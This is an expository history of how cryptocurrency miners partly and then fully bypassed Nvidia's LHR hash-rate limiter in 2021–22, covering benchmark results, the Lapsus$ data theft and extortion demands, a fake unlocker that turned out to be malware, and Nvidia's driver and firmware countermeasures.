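The programs differed in how quickly they reduced speed. NBMiner 39.3 lowered its target by 0.1 percentage points after each lock, at most ten times. NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.6* lowered it by 0.5 points, but only if the previous lock had come within 15 minutes. NebuTech had also raised the default target to 74%, and gave 45.5 MH/s as a typical speed for an RTX 3060 Ti. A later version of T-Rex could raise its target every five minutes and lower it once locks came more than once in two hours, so that over time it would find the highest speed each card could sustain.

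The programs could not detect the lock directly and sometimes misidentified it. One version of T-Rex treated any brief drop in speed as a lock, such as when the owner switched on a monitor. T-Rex's guide also warned against lowering the memory clock speed during mining, because the program might mistake the slowdown for a lock.

lolMiner spent its first three or four minutes measuring how a card behaved at its exact clock speeds, and went on adjusting after that. Its guide advised users to keep the clocks constant and to avoid restarting the program, since either change made what it had learned less useful. These precautions also suggest why some locks came only after many hours. A card running just below the threshold could cross it whenever its speed fluctuated a little.

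The table gives 2Miners' results for the RTX 3080 Ti. The tests ran under Windows, with different settings for different programs.

| Program | Released | Speed per card (MH/s) | Share of full speed | Locks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhoenixMiner, before the lock | | 116 | 100% | |
| PhoenixMiner, locked | | 64 | 55% | |
| NBMiner 39.0 | 15 August 2021 | 77–78 | 67% | Not given |
| GMiner 2.68 | 15 September 2021 | 78 | 67% | 8 in 26 hours |
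| lolMiner 1.33 | 1 October 2021 | 81 | 70% | 4 per card in 26 hours |
| T-Rex 0.24.0 | 7 October 2021 | 79–85 | 68–73% | Not given |
| lolMiner 1.34 | 18 October 2021 | 81 | 69% | 3 in 61.5 hours |
| lolMiner 1.36 | 15 November 2021 | 82 | 71% | 9 in 27 hours |
| NBMiner 40.1 | 24 November 2021 | 83–85 | 72% | Not given |

Some of these speeds are the programs' own readings, and 2Miners checked several of them against the work that reached its pool. Miners prove their work to a pool by sending it shares, which are guesses that meet an easier threshold than a valid block must. Each share represented an average of 8,726 million guesses. The two cards running lolMiner 1.33 sent 2,051 shares in 30.55 hours, which is 162.7 MH/s, or about 81 per card.

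Shares arrive at random, so a count of 2,051 has a typical error of about 2%, and differences of one or two MH/s between the programs mean little. The pool's figure for T-Rex, 86 MH/s, is based on only 149 shares and could easily be 8% off. 2Miners recommended collecting more than 5,000 shares per card. Even so, every program exceeded the locked speed of 64 MH/s by far too much for the difference to be chance.

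Identical cards also behaved differently, so a setting that worked on one might need adjusting on another. With lolMiner 1.34, one of 2Miners' two cards could run at a higher memory clock, but the other locked constantly until 2Miners lowered its clock again.

### What the limiter probably measured

The partial bypass also provides the best evidence of how the detection worked. In HKEPC's test, the same program ran the same algorithm at 69% and at 70%, and the limiter reacted only at 70%. This suggests that the limiter responded to the amount of activity as well as the kind, which does not fit the idea that it simply recognised Ethash's code, such as its hash function.

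Ergo is further evidence against code recognition. Its algorithm, Autolykos2, differs from Ethash but also reads from scattered places in a large table. Miners ran it at full speed on the first RTX 3060s, but it could trigger the lock on later cards. T-Rex's notes, reposted by the forum user legcramp, describe Ergo as "known to be LHR limited". NBMiner's developers also added an Ergo mode. Their notes, as reproduced by NewReleases, suggested starting at 85% of full speed on cards such as the RTX 3060 Ti, and at 100% on the RTX 3080 and others with a faster type of memory. At least after the first version, the detector therefore caught somewhat more than Nvidia's statements about Ethereum implied.

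Mining Ravencoin did not set off the lock, although it also involves reading a large dataset, possibly because it needs much more calculation. One miner's RTX 3080 Ti drew about 225 watts while mining Ergo and 360 while mining Ravencoin.

A high memory load reading alone did not trigger the limiter. 2Miners recorded a load of 88 to 100% while lolMiner was running successfully at about 78 MH/s, compared with 66% on a locked card. Either the readings missed short rests between bursts, or lolMiner filled the time between bursts with other memory traffic that the limiter ignored.

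Ethash makes many scattered memory reads and does little calculation. The limiter probably measured how closely the card's activity matched this pattern over some period, and locked the card when the match passed a threshold. This explanation fits the memory pattern that Smith had pointed out, but Nvidia did not confirm it. Outside tests cannot show which measurements the limiter took, or where on the card or in the driver it took them.

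### What a lock cost the miner

A miner who aimed for a higher percentage got more guesses per second but also more locks, each of which meant a pause. If H is the card's full speed, f the fraction of it that the program attempts, and T the number of seconds between the end of one pause and the next lock, then with T-Rex's 20-second pause the average speed is:

effective rate = fHT / (T + 20)

The card mines at fH for T seconds and then does nothing for 20. For an RTX 3060 Ti, H is about 60 MH/s. Suppose that it locks every 300 seconds at 70% and every 60 seconds at 74%:

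- At 70%: 0.70 × 60 × 300 / 320 = 39.4 MH/s
- At 74%: 0.74 × 60 × 60 / 80 = 33.3 MH/s

In this example, the more ambitious setting is clearly worse. The values of T are invented, and the formula omits the time the program takes to detect a lock.

The same formula shows how often a miner could tolerate locks. At 70%, the card would still average 30 MH/s, its locked speed, if it locked after every 50 seconds of mining. Going from a lock-free 70% to 74% would raise the average speed if the card mined for more than 350 seconds between locks.

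In practice, locks were rare once a program had found a good setting. In 2Miners' test, GMiner 2.68 triggered eight locks in 26 hours. Even with GMiner's longer pause of 30 seconds, the cards lost at most about 0.25% of their mining time. At a more aggressive setting, the same program triggered locks repeatedly from the moment it started. Most of the skill was in finding the highest setting that avoided these repeated locks.

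Nvidia might have made the bypass less attractive by making the lock last longer. At one lock every three and a quarter hours, each lock would have had to last about 78 minutes to cancel the gain on the RTX 3060 Ti. Miners would then have chosen a lower setting to avoid locks, so a longer lock would have reduced the gain but not ended it. It would also have slowed a gamer's card for more than an hour if the card locked by mistake.

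### Mining two coins at once

The partial bypass left about 30% of the card's capacity unused. The limiter did not restrict several other coins, so T-Rex's developers used the spare capacity to mine one of them. Version 0.24.0 of T-Rex, released in October 2021, could mine Ethereum at about 30% of full speed and a second coin at about 70%.

The card had to hold both coins' datasets in memory at once, the developer explained in HotHardware's *Crypto Miners Found A Clever Workaround To NVIDIA's GeForce Hashrate Limiter*. Ethereum's dataset alone took up more than 4 GB by then. According to T-Rex's release notes, mining Ethereum with Ergo needed a card with at least 8 GB. Mining it with Ravencoin needed 8 GB on Linux or 10 GB on Windows, and mining it with Conflux needed 10 GB.

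Liu, in *Cryptominers Bypass Nvidia LHR Limiters By Mining Two Coins at Once*, took the first requirement to mean more than 8 GB and concluded that the RTX 3060 Ti and RTX 3070, which have exactly 8 GB, could not use the method at all. According to the developer's own notes, which are the better guide here, these cards can use it with Ergo and, on Linux, with Ravencoin.

2Miners tried two of the pairs on its RTX 3080 Ti cards, after first measuring Ergo and Ravencoin alone:

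| Set-up | Ethereum (MH/s) | Second coin (MH/s) | Share of each coin's full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum alone, partial bypass | 79–85 | | 68–73% |
| Ergo alone | | 259 | 100% |
| Ravencoin alone | | 54–56 | 100% |
| Ethereum and Ergo | 26–30 | 196–202 | 22–26% and 76–78% |
| Ethereum and Ravencoin | 34–35 | 35–37 | 29–30% and about 65% |

In both pairs, the two shares add up to roughly the card's full capacity. The Ergo pair began at about 35 MH/s of Ethereum and 180 MH/s of Ergo, close to the 35.4 and 183.3 in TechSpot's *New software circumvents Nvidia's LHR limiter by dual mining* (2021). Over the next two hours, T-Rex lowered the Ethereum rate from 30% of full speed to 22 or 23%. 2Miners judged this pair too unstable and had better results with Ravencoin, which fits the other evidence that Ergo could trigger the lock by itself and Ravencoin did not.

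T-Rex's new mode, which legcramp announced on the forum as a full unlock, used the card's full capacity by mining a second coin alongside Ethereum. It produced less Ethereum than the ordinary partial bypass. Whether it earned more overall depended on the price of the second coin, and 2Miners found that it could under some conditions.

Liu thought it odd that T-Rex did not offer the opposite split, with 70% for Ethereum, the more profitable coin. The developers did not explain this in their release notes. A likely reason is that the second coin's memory reads also counted towards the threshold. A card mining Ethereum at 70% was already close to locking, and mining a second memory-heavy coin in the remaining time could have pushed it over the threshold.

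### Adjusting to the tolerance

Games and scientific programs also read from scattered places in memory, though less intensively than Ethash, so a limiter that detects mining by the card's behaviour has to tolerate some of these reads. If it had reacted to the slightest resemblance to mining, it would have slowed some of these programs down, and Nvidia had promised gamers that it would not.

Miners could find the limit of this tolerance by trial and error. A lock caused an obvious drop in speed, usually within minutes, and cleared after a short rest. Miners could test their own cards as often as they liked without Nvidia knowing. Once a developer had found a workable setting, everyone who downloaded the program could start from it and let the automatic tuning adjust it. Random delays before the lock would have slowed the search, but they would also have given miners more time at full speed.

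Nvidia could respond more directly by lowering the threshold, and it evidently did so in the third version of the limiter, used on the RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB. The later lolMiner 1.47 reached only 55 to 58% of full speed on those cards, compared with 76 to 78% on most limited cards. Miners who adjusted to the new threshold still got slightly more than the half speed Nvidia had aimed for.

Any detector that tolerates some of the activity it is meant to stop has the same problem. People who can observe how it reacts will stay just below the level that triggers it, so in practice it only limits them to that level, however severe the penalty for exceeding it.

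## The theft of Nvidia's data and the full bypass of May 2022

By February 2022, miners had been running limited cards at about 70% of full speed for six months, but nobody had publicly shown how to reach full speed on cards with the second version of the limiter. On 23 February, Nvidia discovered that intruders had broken into its network. They had copied source code for its drivers and firmware, and they first demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter. Ten weeks later, within ten days of one another, five mining programs began running most limited cards at full speed. The timing made a connection to the theft look likely, but the public evidence doesn't prove one.

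### The theft and the demands

The intruders belonged to Lapsus$, a group that stole companies' data and threatened to publish it. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), the group operated mainly from the United Kingdom and Brazil and had eight to ten known members in April 2022, some of them teenagers. They often got into companies by tricking employees or buying stolen passwords, and they announced their attacks to tens of thousands of followers on the messaging service Telegram. The review identifies Nvidia only in its footnotes, calling it "a technology company" in the main text.

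ITPro's *Hacking group leaks Nvidia data following alleged ransomware attack* reported that Lapsus$ took responsibility on 26 February and said it had copied more than a terabyte of data. The group claimed to have schematics, driver code and firmware code. In a statement to Fox Business for *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, Nvidia acknowledged that the intruder had taken employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" and was leaking them online. It said it had found no sign of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files, and no link to the war in Ukraine, which began the day after Nvidia discovered the intrusion.

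In a message quoted by the security company Sophos, the group demanded a firmware update that would lift the limit on every RTX 30 card. It did not ask for money at first. If Nvidia refused, the group would publish a folder of hardware files, which it said held 250 GB, according to Digital Trends. Around the end of February it released a first archive of 18.8 GB. AleksandarK reported in *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware, and Hash Rate* that this unpacked to more than 400,000 files, mostly source code.

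On 1 March the group changed its demand, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). It now wanted Nvidia to make its drivers for current and future cards open source by Friday 4 March. That would have helped miners too, since anyone could then have removed whatever part of the limiter the drivers contained.

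Nvidia did not give in. The Cyber Safety Review Board says Lapsus$ released about 150 GB in total. If that figure and the group's own figure for the size of the hardware folder are both right, Lapsus$ never published the whole folder.

### The bypass for sale

Lapsus$ also claimed to have a working bypass for the second version of the limiter and offered it for sale. The group listed the supported chips as GA102 to GA104, which covers the limited cards from the RTX 3060 Ti to the RTX 3080 Ti but not the smaller chip in the RTX 3060. Digital Trends reported that buyers would not have to replace their card's firmware.

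AleksandarK and HotHardware's *Hackers Threaten NVIDIA With 1TB Data Leak* both reported this offer together with the original demand, although the Cyber Safety Review Board writes that the group made it after its extortion attempt had failed. The price of $1 million, plus a share of the buyer's proceeds, came later.

The demand conflicted with the offer, because the bypass would have been worthless if Nvidia had removed the limiter. The demand also suggests that Lapsus$ could not make cards accept its own firmware, since otherwise it would not have needed an update from Nvidia. This is weak evidence, though, because the group enjoyed publicity and may have made the demand mainly for effect.

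Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* (2022) doubted that even a large mining operation would pay $1 million, because free programs already restored part of the speed and Ethereum mining was due to end that year. A rough calculation supports this doubt. An RTX 3080 Ti at full speed made about $3.50 a day in February 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs*. For a miner already running at 70%, the bypass would have added about $1.05 per card per day, or about $205 over the 195 days from 4 March to the Merge. A buyer would have needed nearly 4,900 such cards to recover the $1 million. In March the buyer could not have known whether mining would last that long or whether the price of Ethereum, which later fell, would hold up.

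It isn't known whether anyone paid. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it was not aware of Lapsus$ selling any stolen data. PC Gamer wrote in *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* that arrests had probably stopped the group from publishing the bypass. It is also unclear whether the bypass existed or worked.

### What stolen source code gives an attacker

Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. Companies like Nvidia normally distribute only the compiled version, which a processor can run but people can barely understand. Miners had therefore studied the limiter by changing a setting and seeing whether the card slowed down.

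With the limiter's source code, they could have looked up which measurements it took, where it set the threshold, and whether the driver or the card imposed the limit. The code might also have shown a switch that Nvidia's engineers used to turn the limiter off, like the internal code that Nvidia had accidentally shipped in driver 470.05. Programming mistakes would have been easier to find too.

But reading the code does not let anyone run a changed version on the card, because the card's boot ROM rejects firmware without Nvidia's signature. Someone with a stolen signing key could sign firmware that had no limiter, and the card would accept it, though the key would not reveal how the limiter worked.

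If someone found a mistake by reading the source code, Nvidia could correct it in the next release, at least for owners who installed it. A leak of the firmware key would be much harder to fix, because the check starts in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite.

Lapsus$ did leak two signing certificates, but they were for Windows software. Such certificates identify a program's publisher, as the security company ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) explains. Criminals soon used them to sign malware, and TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* (2022) warned that people could mistake it for genuine Nvidia updates. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them for drivers, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*.

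In principle, a miner could have used one of these certificates to sign an altered Nvidia driver, and Windows would have loaded it. A limited card might then have run at full speed, depending on what else the "secure handshake" checked, which Nvidia never explained. The miner could not have used the certificates to sign firmware for the card itself.

The firmware keys probably did not leak. In the discussion under AleksandarK's report, one forum user who had looked through the files reported finding Nvidia's signing program and both release and debug versions of every firmware. The user doubted that the keys were there, but had not looked closely. The debug versions could matter because a signed copy of firmware without the limiter would have been as useful to miners as a key. The user did not say whether ordinary cards would accept the debug versions.

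### The false unlocker

The same month, a developer using the name Sergey announced the "RTX LHR v2 Unlocker", a free tool that would supposedly restore full speed by altering the card's firmware. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA RTX LHR BIOS v2 Unlocker Tool Bypasses Crypto Mining Restrictions* reproduced its claims, which included up to 115 MH/s for an RTX 3080 Ti and 100 MH/s for an RTX 3080. In a list of questions and answers that came with the tool, Sergey said it could not be a scam because it was free.

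The tool was malware. On 23 February, three days before the planned release, Tom's Hardware updated its article to warn that the installer appeared to infect PowerShell, a Windows program for running commands, and removed its links to the download. Mujtaba also added a warning at the top of an article that still described the tool as working.

The claims should have looked doubtful from the start. Altered firmware needs Nvidia's signature, so a working tool would have meant that Sergey had the signing key or had found a way around the check. A reader made roughly this point in a comment on the Tom's Hardware article. Tom's Hardware was also sceptical, and found it odd to announce such a tool in advance instead of publishing it. The tool also required graphics drivers that Sergey had modified. A driver has more control over a computer than an ordinary program, so anyone who installed them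 would have been trusting a stranger with the whole machine, including any cryptocurrency wallet on it.

The tool was announced before Lapsus$ had released any files, so it did not come from the leak. It made the first genuine full bypass for Linux, released in May, harder for miners to trust, because that program also came from a small developer and also requested full control of the computer.

### Full speed in May 2022

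On Saturday 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced on Twitter that it was the first to "FULLY UNLOCK" the limiter, in a post that The Cryptonomist (2022) reproduced. The bypass was in version 0.5.4.0 of its program QuickMiner, a release candidate (a version still in testing) that ran only on Windows. It worked on every limited card except the RTX 3050 and the RTX 3080 12GB, which had the third version of the limiter. The next day, NiceHash's website for managing mining machines went down for a while, possibly because of the extra visitors, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022).

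Independent tests mattered more than usual because of the earlier fake unlocker. TechPowerUp reported that the Polish site Benchmark.pl measured 117 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti, compared with 85 to 88 MH/s with a partial bypass. 2Miners' RTX 3080 Ti cards had started at almost exactly the same speed, 117 MH/s, before the lock took effect.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested the program on two cards. The hash rate of the RTX 3080 Ti rose from 77 MH/s to between 108 and 110 MH/s, while that of the RTX 3080 12GB stayed at about 65 MH/s, as NiceHash had said it would. The RTX 3080 Ti's memory can deliver 912 GB per second at its rated speed. Each guess requires 8,192 bytes, so the memory allows about 111 MH/s, and the limiter therefore no longer had any noticeable effect on that card.

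Heat limited that card's speed instead. Its memory reached 108°C, so the tester chose a medium setting to keep it below 110°C. PC Gamer also mentioned a couple of people whose limited RTX 3060s showed no improvement, one of them even after reinstalling the program.

NebuTech released its own full bypass about a day after NiceHash. NebuTech's *NBMiner v41.0* notes list support for Windows and Linux, and Neowin's *NBMiner brings 100% Nvidia LHR unlock to Linux for the first time* reported that the bypass was the first for Linux. This mattered for large mining farms, most of which ran Linux and so could not use QuickMiner.

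NebuTech removed its older, partial method from the program. It advised miners who had problems to set their memory clock 100 to 200 MHz lower than before, probably because the memory was now under a heavier load and a clock speed that had been stable at 70% could cause crashes at 100%.

The other programs followed within days. Kryptex's *Changelog* (2022) lists the dates on which the company added each one to its mining application, which runs other developers' programs. The programs themselves may have come out slightly earlier. The changelog also shows that Kryptex was using NBMiner, although news reports, including Mann's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* (2022), treated Kryptex as another company with a similar bypass.

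| Date in May 2022 | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | QuickMiner 0.5.4.0 | Full speed on v1 and v2 cards, Windows only |
| 8 | NBMiner 41.0 | Full speed, Windows and Linux |
| 11 | T-Rex 0.26.1 | Full speed |
| 12 | GMiner 2.93 | Full speed |
| 17 at the latest | lolMiner 1.50 | Full speed |
| 17 at the latest | NBMiner 41.5 and GMiner 2.96 | About 90% on v3 cards |
| 19 | QuickMiner 0.5.4.2 | About 90% on v3 cards |

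A post on the Hiveon forum, *Lhr unlock miners*, listed the full bypasses in T-Rex, lolMiner, GMiner and NBMiner and their fees, which were about 0.7% of what the user mined for lolMiner and 1% for the others. Raising a card from 70% to 100% of its full speed increased the coins it mined by about 43%, far more than the fee.

The third version of the limiter was partly bypassed less than two weeks later. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) covered NiceHash's announcement of 19 May, which got most of the attention, but NBMiner and GMiner had reached 90% first. The bypass raised the RTX 3080 12GB to about 104 MH/s, from the 65 MH/s that Tom's Hardware had measured earlier in the month. TechPowerUp expected the remaining 10% to be unlocked eventually. The method that fully unlocked the older cards did not work on the new ones without further effort,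 which suggests that Nvidia had changed more than the threshold in the third version.

### What is known about the method

NiceHash did not explain how its bypass worked. Mann presumed that the company wanted to make it harder for Nvidia to fix the limiter, and KitGuru presumed that it wanted to stop rivals from copying the method. NiceHash had good reason to worry about both, especially copying, since miners could switch programs in minutes.

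According to its instructions, NBMiner had to run with administrator rights to reach full speed. These rights let a program do things that Windows or Linux otherwise forbids, such as loading its own driver or changing memory that belongs to another part of the system. The partial bypass worked by pacing the mining program's own activity, which by itself doesn't require special access. The new method therefore probably interfered with Nvidia's driver while it was running, or sent commands to the card that ordinary programs cannot send.

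The driver versions support the same conclusion, but only weakly. NebuTech had tested its bypass with driver 512.15 on Windows and 510.60 on Linux, and warned of possible problems with others. A program that changes a driver in memory has to find the right place in it, and that place can move with every release. However, Kryptex was already recommending 512-series drivers for T-Rex's partial bypass on 3 May, so the partial methods depended on the driver too.

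Both drivers were Nvidia's own releases, and NebuTech's instructions did not involve changing the firmware, so the software would have passed the signature checks, which test it when it is loaded. If the bypass worked by altering a running driver, it relied on the miner's control of the computer rather than on any flaw in those checks.

It is also unclear whether the first bypass switched the limiter off or only hid Ethash from it. KitGuru wrote that QuickMiner lifted the limit only for Ethash and left other algorithms restricted. That would suggest the bypass only hid Ethash, because switching the limiter off should also have lifted the limit on Ergo, the other coin that could trigger it. But Tom's Hardware pointed out that QuickMiner could mine only Ethash at the time, so its restriction to one algorithm may have had nothing to do with the limiter.

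### Why several developers succeeded at once

Nobody had fully bypassed the second version for a year, and then five developers did so in ten days, which some people found suspicious. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* asked whether the teams were talking to each other or Nvidia had helped them, and noted that AMD was about to launch three new graphics cards. It offered no evidence for either idea. Nvidia could also have removed the limiter openly in a new driver, as it did in October, so it had little need to help developers in secret.

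The leak is a more serious candidate. Lapsus$ had published driver source code about ten weeks before NiceHash's announcement, plausibly long enough for a programmer to find the relevant code and build something from it. The files were free to download, so every developer had the same opportunity at the same time. Like the later bypasses, the one Lapsus$ advertised needed no new firmware and covered the second version of the limiter but not the third, although cards with the third version had been on sale since January.

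Neither resemblance proves much. Almost any practical bypass would have avoided the firmware because of its signature checks, and the third version was newer and affected only two models. The FBI's statement that it knew of no sales doesn't rule out the leak as a source either, since developers would not have had to buy the data. But the mining developers had studied the limiter for at least nine months and had been getting steadily closer to full speed without any stolen code. One Tom's Hardware reader was already getting 95 MH/s from an RTX 3080 Ti with T-Rex, about 80% of full speed.

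Copying could explain the later releases. Once QuickMiner was available, other developers could run it and watch which parts of the driver it touched. T-Rex followed in four days and GMiner in five, which is enough time for an experienced programmer who knows what to look for. Learning that a full bypass was possible would also have helped. Copying is harder to credit for NBMiner, because NebuTech would have had to reverse-engineer a Windows program and adapt its method to Linux in about a day. NebuTech more likely had its own bypass finished or nearly finished.

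Competition may explain why it appeared just one day later. A developer with a private bypass can use it on their own cards, and Nvidia cannot fix a weakness it doesn't know about. Once a rival publishes, secrecy is pointless, and each day of waiting sends paying users to the rival. Several teams working separately could therefore have released their results almost together, even if they had finished weeks apart. The approaching end of Ethereum mining gave them another reason not to wait.

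Some evidence suggests that the teams were working in parallel. The reader with the 95 MH/s card also wrote that T-Rex's developers were trying to bypass the limiter entirely. But T-Rex 0.25.15, the last release before the full bypass, still extended and fine-tuned the partial method. The developers probably would not have done that work if they had expected to replace the method within days. They may have been working on a full bypass and then finished it quickly using QuickMiner as a guide.

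It is not publicly known whether the stolen code contributed to the bypass. None of the developers is on record as having used it, and nobody has published a comparison of their programs with it. The dates best fit parallel work by NiceHash and NebuTech, followed by some copying, but the leaked code could still have helped either of them.

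## Nvidia's repairs and the cards they could not reach

Nvidia could repair the limiter in cards it had yet to make, and everyone who bought one of those cards got the change. It did this in May 2021, when it revised the RTX 3060, and in January 2022, when it gave two new models a stricter limiter. It could repair cards that miners already owned only by releasing a new driver, and miners could wait for test reports before deciding whether to install it.

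### The revised RTX 3060

According to Nvidia, new RTX 3060s required driver 466.27 from mid-May 2021, and that driver also updated the limiter. Smith confirmed that 466.27, despite its lower number, was newer than 470.05, the faulty developer driver that Nvidia wanted to block. Nvidia develops several branches of its driver in parallel, so a higher version number doesn't always mean a newer driver. A card that only checked for version 466.27 or higher would have accepted 470.05, so the revised cards needed another way to exclude it.

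Smith suspected that Nvidia had burnt one or two eFuses in the new chips so that they would accept only newer firmware, which in turn would accept only newer drivers. An eFuse is a tiny link inside a chip that the manufacturer can permanently break with a pulse of current. The fuse would have stopped an owner from loading the January 2021 firmware onto a new card and going back to driver 470.05, but it would have had no effect on the driver without the check in the firmware.

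This remains a guess because Nvidia said little about the change, but the cards had the necessary parts. The firmware for their internal controllers includes a "fuse version", which the start-up software uses with fuses in the chip to select the right signature.

The revised card's new device ID was a simpler barrier. TechPowerUp (2021) had expected a new ID, and its firmware archive confirms the change. The original firmware in TechPowerUp's *Inno3D RTX 3060 12 GB 12 GB BIOS* (2021) has the ID 2503, while the revised card's firmware in TechPowerUp's *Gigabyte RTX 3060 12 GB 12 GB BIOS* (2022) has 2504. Driver 470.05 did not recognise the new ID, and miners who tried to install it got a message that the driver had found no device. The new ID would explain why 470.05 did not work on revised cards, even without a fuse. A determined owner might have edited the driver's list of IDs or tried the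 old firmware, but the fuse would have stopped the old firmware.

A Taiwanese card maker gave the Hong Kong site HKEPC a third account, which HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 3060 Could Get GA106-302 GPU Revision* reported. The card maker said Nvidia had stopped making the original chip, the GA106-300, and replaced it with the GA106-302, which had extra hardware checks to defeat dummy display plugs. Nobody described these checks in detail. Smith presumed that the chip had not changed. The new part number is consistent with both accounts, since Nvidia could sell one design under two numbers depending on which fuses it had burnt.

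Nvidia did not relabel the revised cards, but Gigabyte listed five of its RTX 3060 models as "Revision 2.0", according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*.

The limited RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 also required driver version 466.47 or later, according to release notes that Bobmitch (2021) copied to a forum run by the card maker EVGA. A minimum version was even more necessary for these cards than for the RTX 3060, because Nvidia had been selling the three models without a limit since 2020, so there were months' worth of signed drivers that weren't designed to slow them down.

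### The cards already sold

These repairs did not affect the first RTX 3060s, which had the old device ID and none of the new fuses. Nvidia could not change either on cards that miners already had. Its promise not to slow down cards already sold would not have prevented a fix, because buyers of these first cards had known about the limit from the start.

Some owners deliberately avoided firmware updates. In the HardForum thread *Does the NBMiner ethereum -LHR bypass only work with newer versions*, one owner described an RTX 3060 bought in March 2021 that mined at 50 MH/s with driver 470.05. The owner had stopped updating EVGA's tuning program at version 1.2.1 because the release notes suggested that later versions would update the card's firmware.

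The same owner then lost the full speed by buying a second card, a limited RTX 3060 Ti. The new card needed a 471-series driver, and a Windows machine runs all its current Nvidia cards from one driver. Installing that driver cut the old card to 26 MH/s. NBMiner's partial bypass did not help, although other limited RTX 3060s were reaching 34 MH/s with it. Nvidia's repair could therefore affect an old card if its owner installed a new one in the same machine. Miners with enough computers avoided this by keeping old and new cards in separate machines.

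Cards with the first version of the limiter kept their advantage long after Nvidia withdrew driver 470.05. On 3 May 2022, nearly 14 months after the withdrawal, Kryptex was still telling owners of these cards to use that driver. On Linux, where 470.05 was not available, lolMiner 1.49 got about 87% of full speed from first-version cards with the old driver 460.39, compared with about 79% from cards with the second version of the limiter.

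### Drivers and the partial bypass

In late 2021, miners began to suspect that Nvidia was using new drivers to counter the partial bypass. In the discussion of NebuTech's *NBMiner v39.7* (2021), one user wrote that driver 496.69 made many people's hash rates drop after a few minutes, and told another user to roll back. A third reported stable mining after returning to driver 472.12 and an older version of NBMiner.

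But the drops also affected cards without a limiter. Kryptex's *DO NOT update Nvidia drivers to version 496!* (2021) reported that GTX 10 cards, an older generation that Nvidia had never limited, had fallen to between 2 and 6 MH/s. A GTX 1060 6GB has a memory bandwidth of 192 GB per second, enough for about 23 MH/s, so this drop was much larger than the limiter's, which halves the speed. Kryptex hoped it was a bug, which seems the most likely explanation. Mining software also caused some of the trouble. NebuTech's *Releases* lists a fix in NBMiner 40.1 for the previous version, which had detected nonexistent locks when run with the latest drivers.

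The evidence from early 2022 is better but still limited. In February, Tom's Hardware reported that recent drivers appeared to counter the partial bypass and that cards like the RTX 3080 Ti were back to about 60 MH/s, close to the 64 MH/s 2Miners had measured on a locked card. Tom's Hardware didn't give the driver versions or describe a test.

Mining developers adapted their programs within a few months at most. lolMiner 1.47 added support for all of the 510-series Linux drivers, and its developer recommended them because the bypass was more stable on them. T-Rex 0.25.15 required a 512-series driver on Windows or a 510-series driver on Linux. For a while in spring 2022, miners therefore had a reason to update, which suggests that not every new driver made the limiter stricter. Nvidia may have changed the detection in a way that happened to make it easier to avoid triggering, or it may have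 changed something else.

### Driver 512.95

Nvidia responded much more clearly to the full bypass. It released driver 512.95 on 24 May 2022, 17 days after NiceHash announced the bypass. *Nvidia's latest Game Ready 512.95 driver restores LHR crypto mining limiter* (Murtaza, 2022) describes a YouTube video that showed an RTX 3060 mining at 25 MH/s with the new driver, compared with 46 MH/s for an unlocked card.

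The developers of the bypasses confirmed this, which is stronger evidence than one video of one card. According to the notes for NBMiner 42.2, its bypass no longer worked with Windows drivers from 512.95 onward or Linux drivers from 515 onward, and users should avoid those versions. lolMiner 1.51 came with the same warning about the 515 series. A driver update can accidentally break a bypass that depends on the driver's inner workings. The developers had usually adapted to new drivers before, but this time they seem not to have managed it. In October 2022, miners on the Hiveon forum were still recommending the old 510-series drivers for the full bypass.

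Version 512.95 was a good repair technically, but owners could refuse it or remove it. The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Restores Cryptocurrency Mining Limiter in GeForce RTX 30 Series* suggested that miners might want to avoid it. The day after the release, Kryptex's *Do not update your Nvidia driver* (2022) told users who had already updated to remove the new driver with a program called DDU and install version 512.15. This took a few minutes and brought an RTX 3060 from 25 back to 46 MH/s, which earned its owner 84% more coins.

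New versions of NBMiner and lolMiner then bypassed the limiter on more of the old drivers. According to NebuTech, NBMiner 42.0 should work with every driver before the 515 series. lolMiner 1.51 added support for the 470 and 472 series. This made it easier to keep a rig on whichever old driver ran best.

Nvidia could have made driver 512.95 the minimum for newly made cards, as it had with 466.27 a year earlier. Neither Murtaza nor Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Latest Driver Update Tackles Cryptomining Crack* mentions such a requirement. It would have come late anyway, since the Merge was less than four months away and miners already owned most of the cards they would ever use for Ethereum.

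### Rollback protection

Before the RTX 3060 went on sale, Nvidia said that owners could not restore full mining speed by going back to an older driver, according to XDA Developers. This was true until Nvidia released driver 470.05, which mistakenly allowed full-speed mining. To prevent owners from going back to that driver, the card would have had to store a record that it had run a newer one.

Engineers call this rollback protection. It is a standard precaution for firmware, because an attacker who cannot forge a signature may still be able to install an old, genuinely signed version with a known flaw. *Asset*, a chapter of a guide to firmware security, therefore advises checking the version of new firmware as well as its signature. A common design uses a counter made of fuses, which can only go up:

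1. The manufacturer puts a security number in the signed part of each release, so that nobody can alter it without invalidating the signature. It raises the number only when it wants to shut out everything older.
2. When the device starts, the chip compares this number with the number of fuses it has burnt. If the release has the lower number, the chip rejects it.
3. If the release has the higher number and a valid signature, the chip burns more fuses until the two match.

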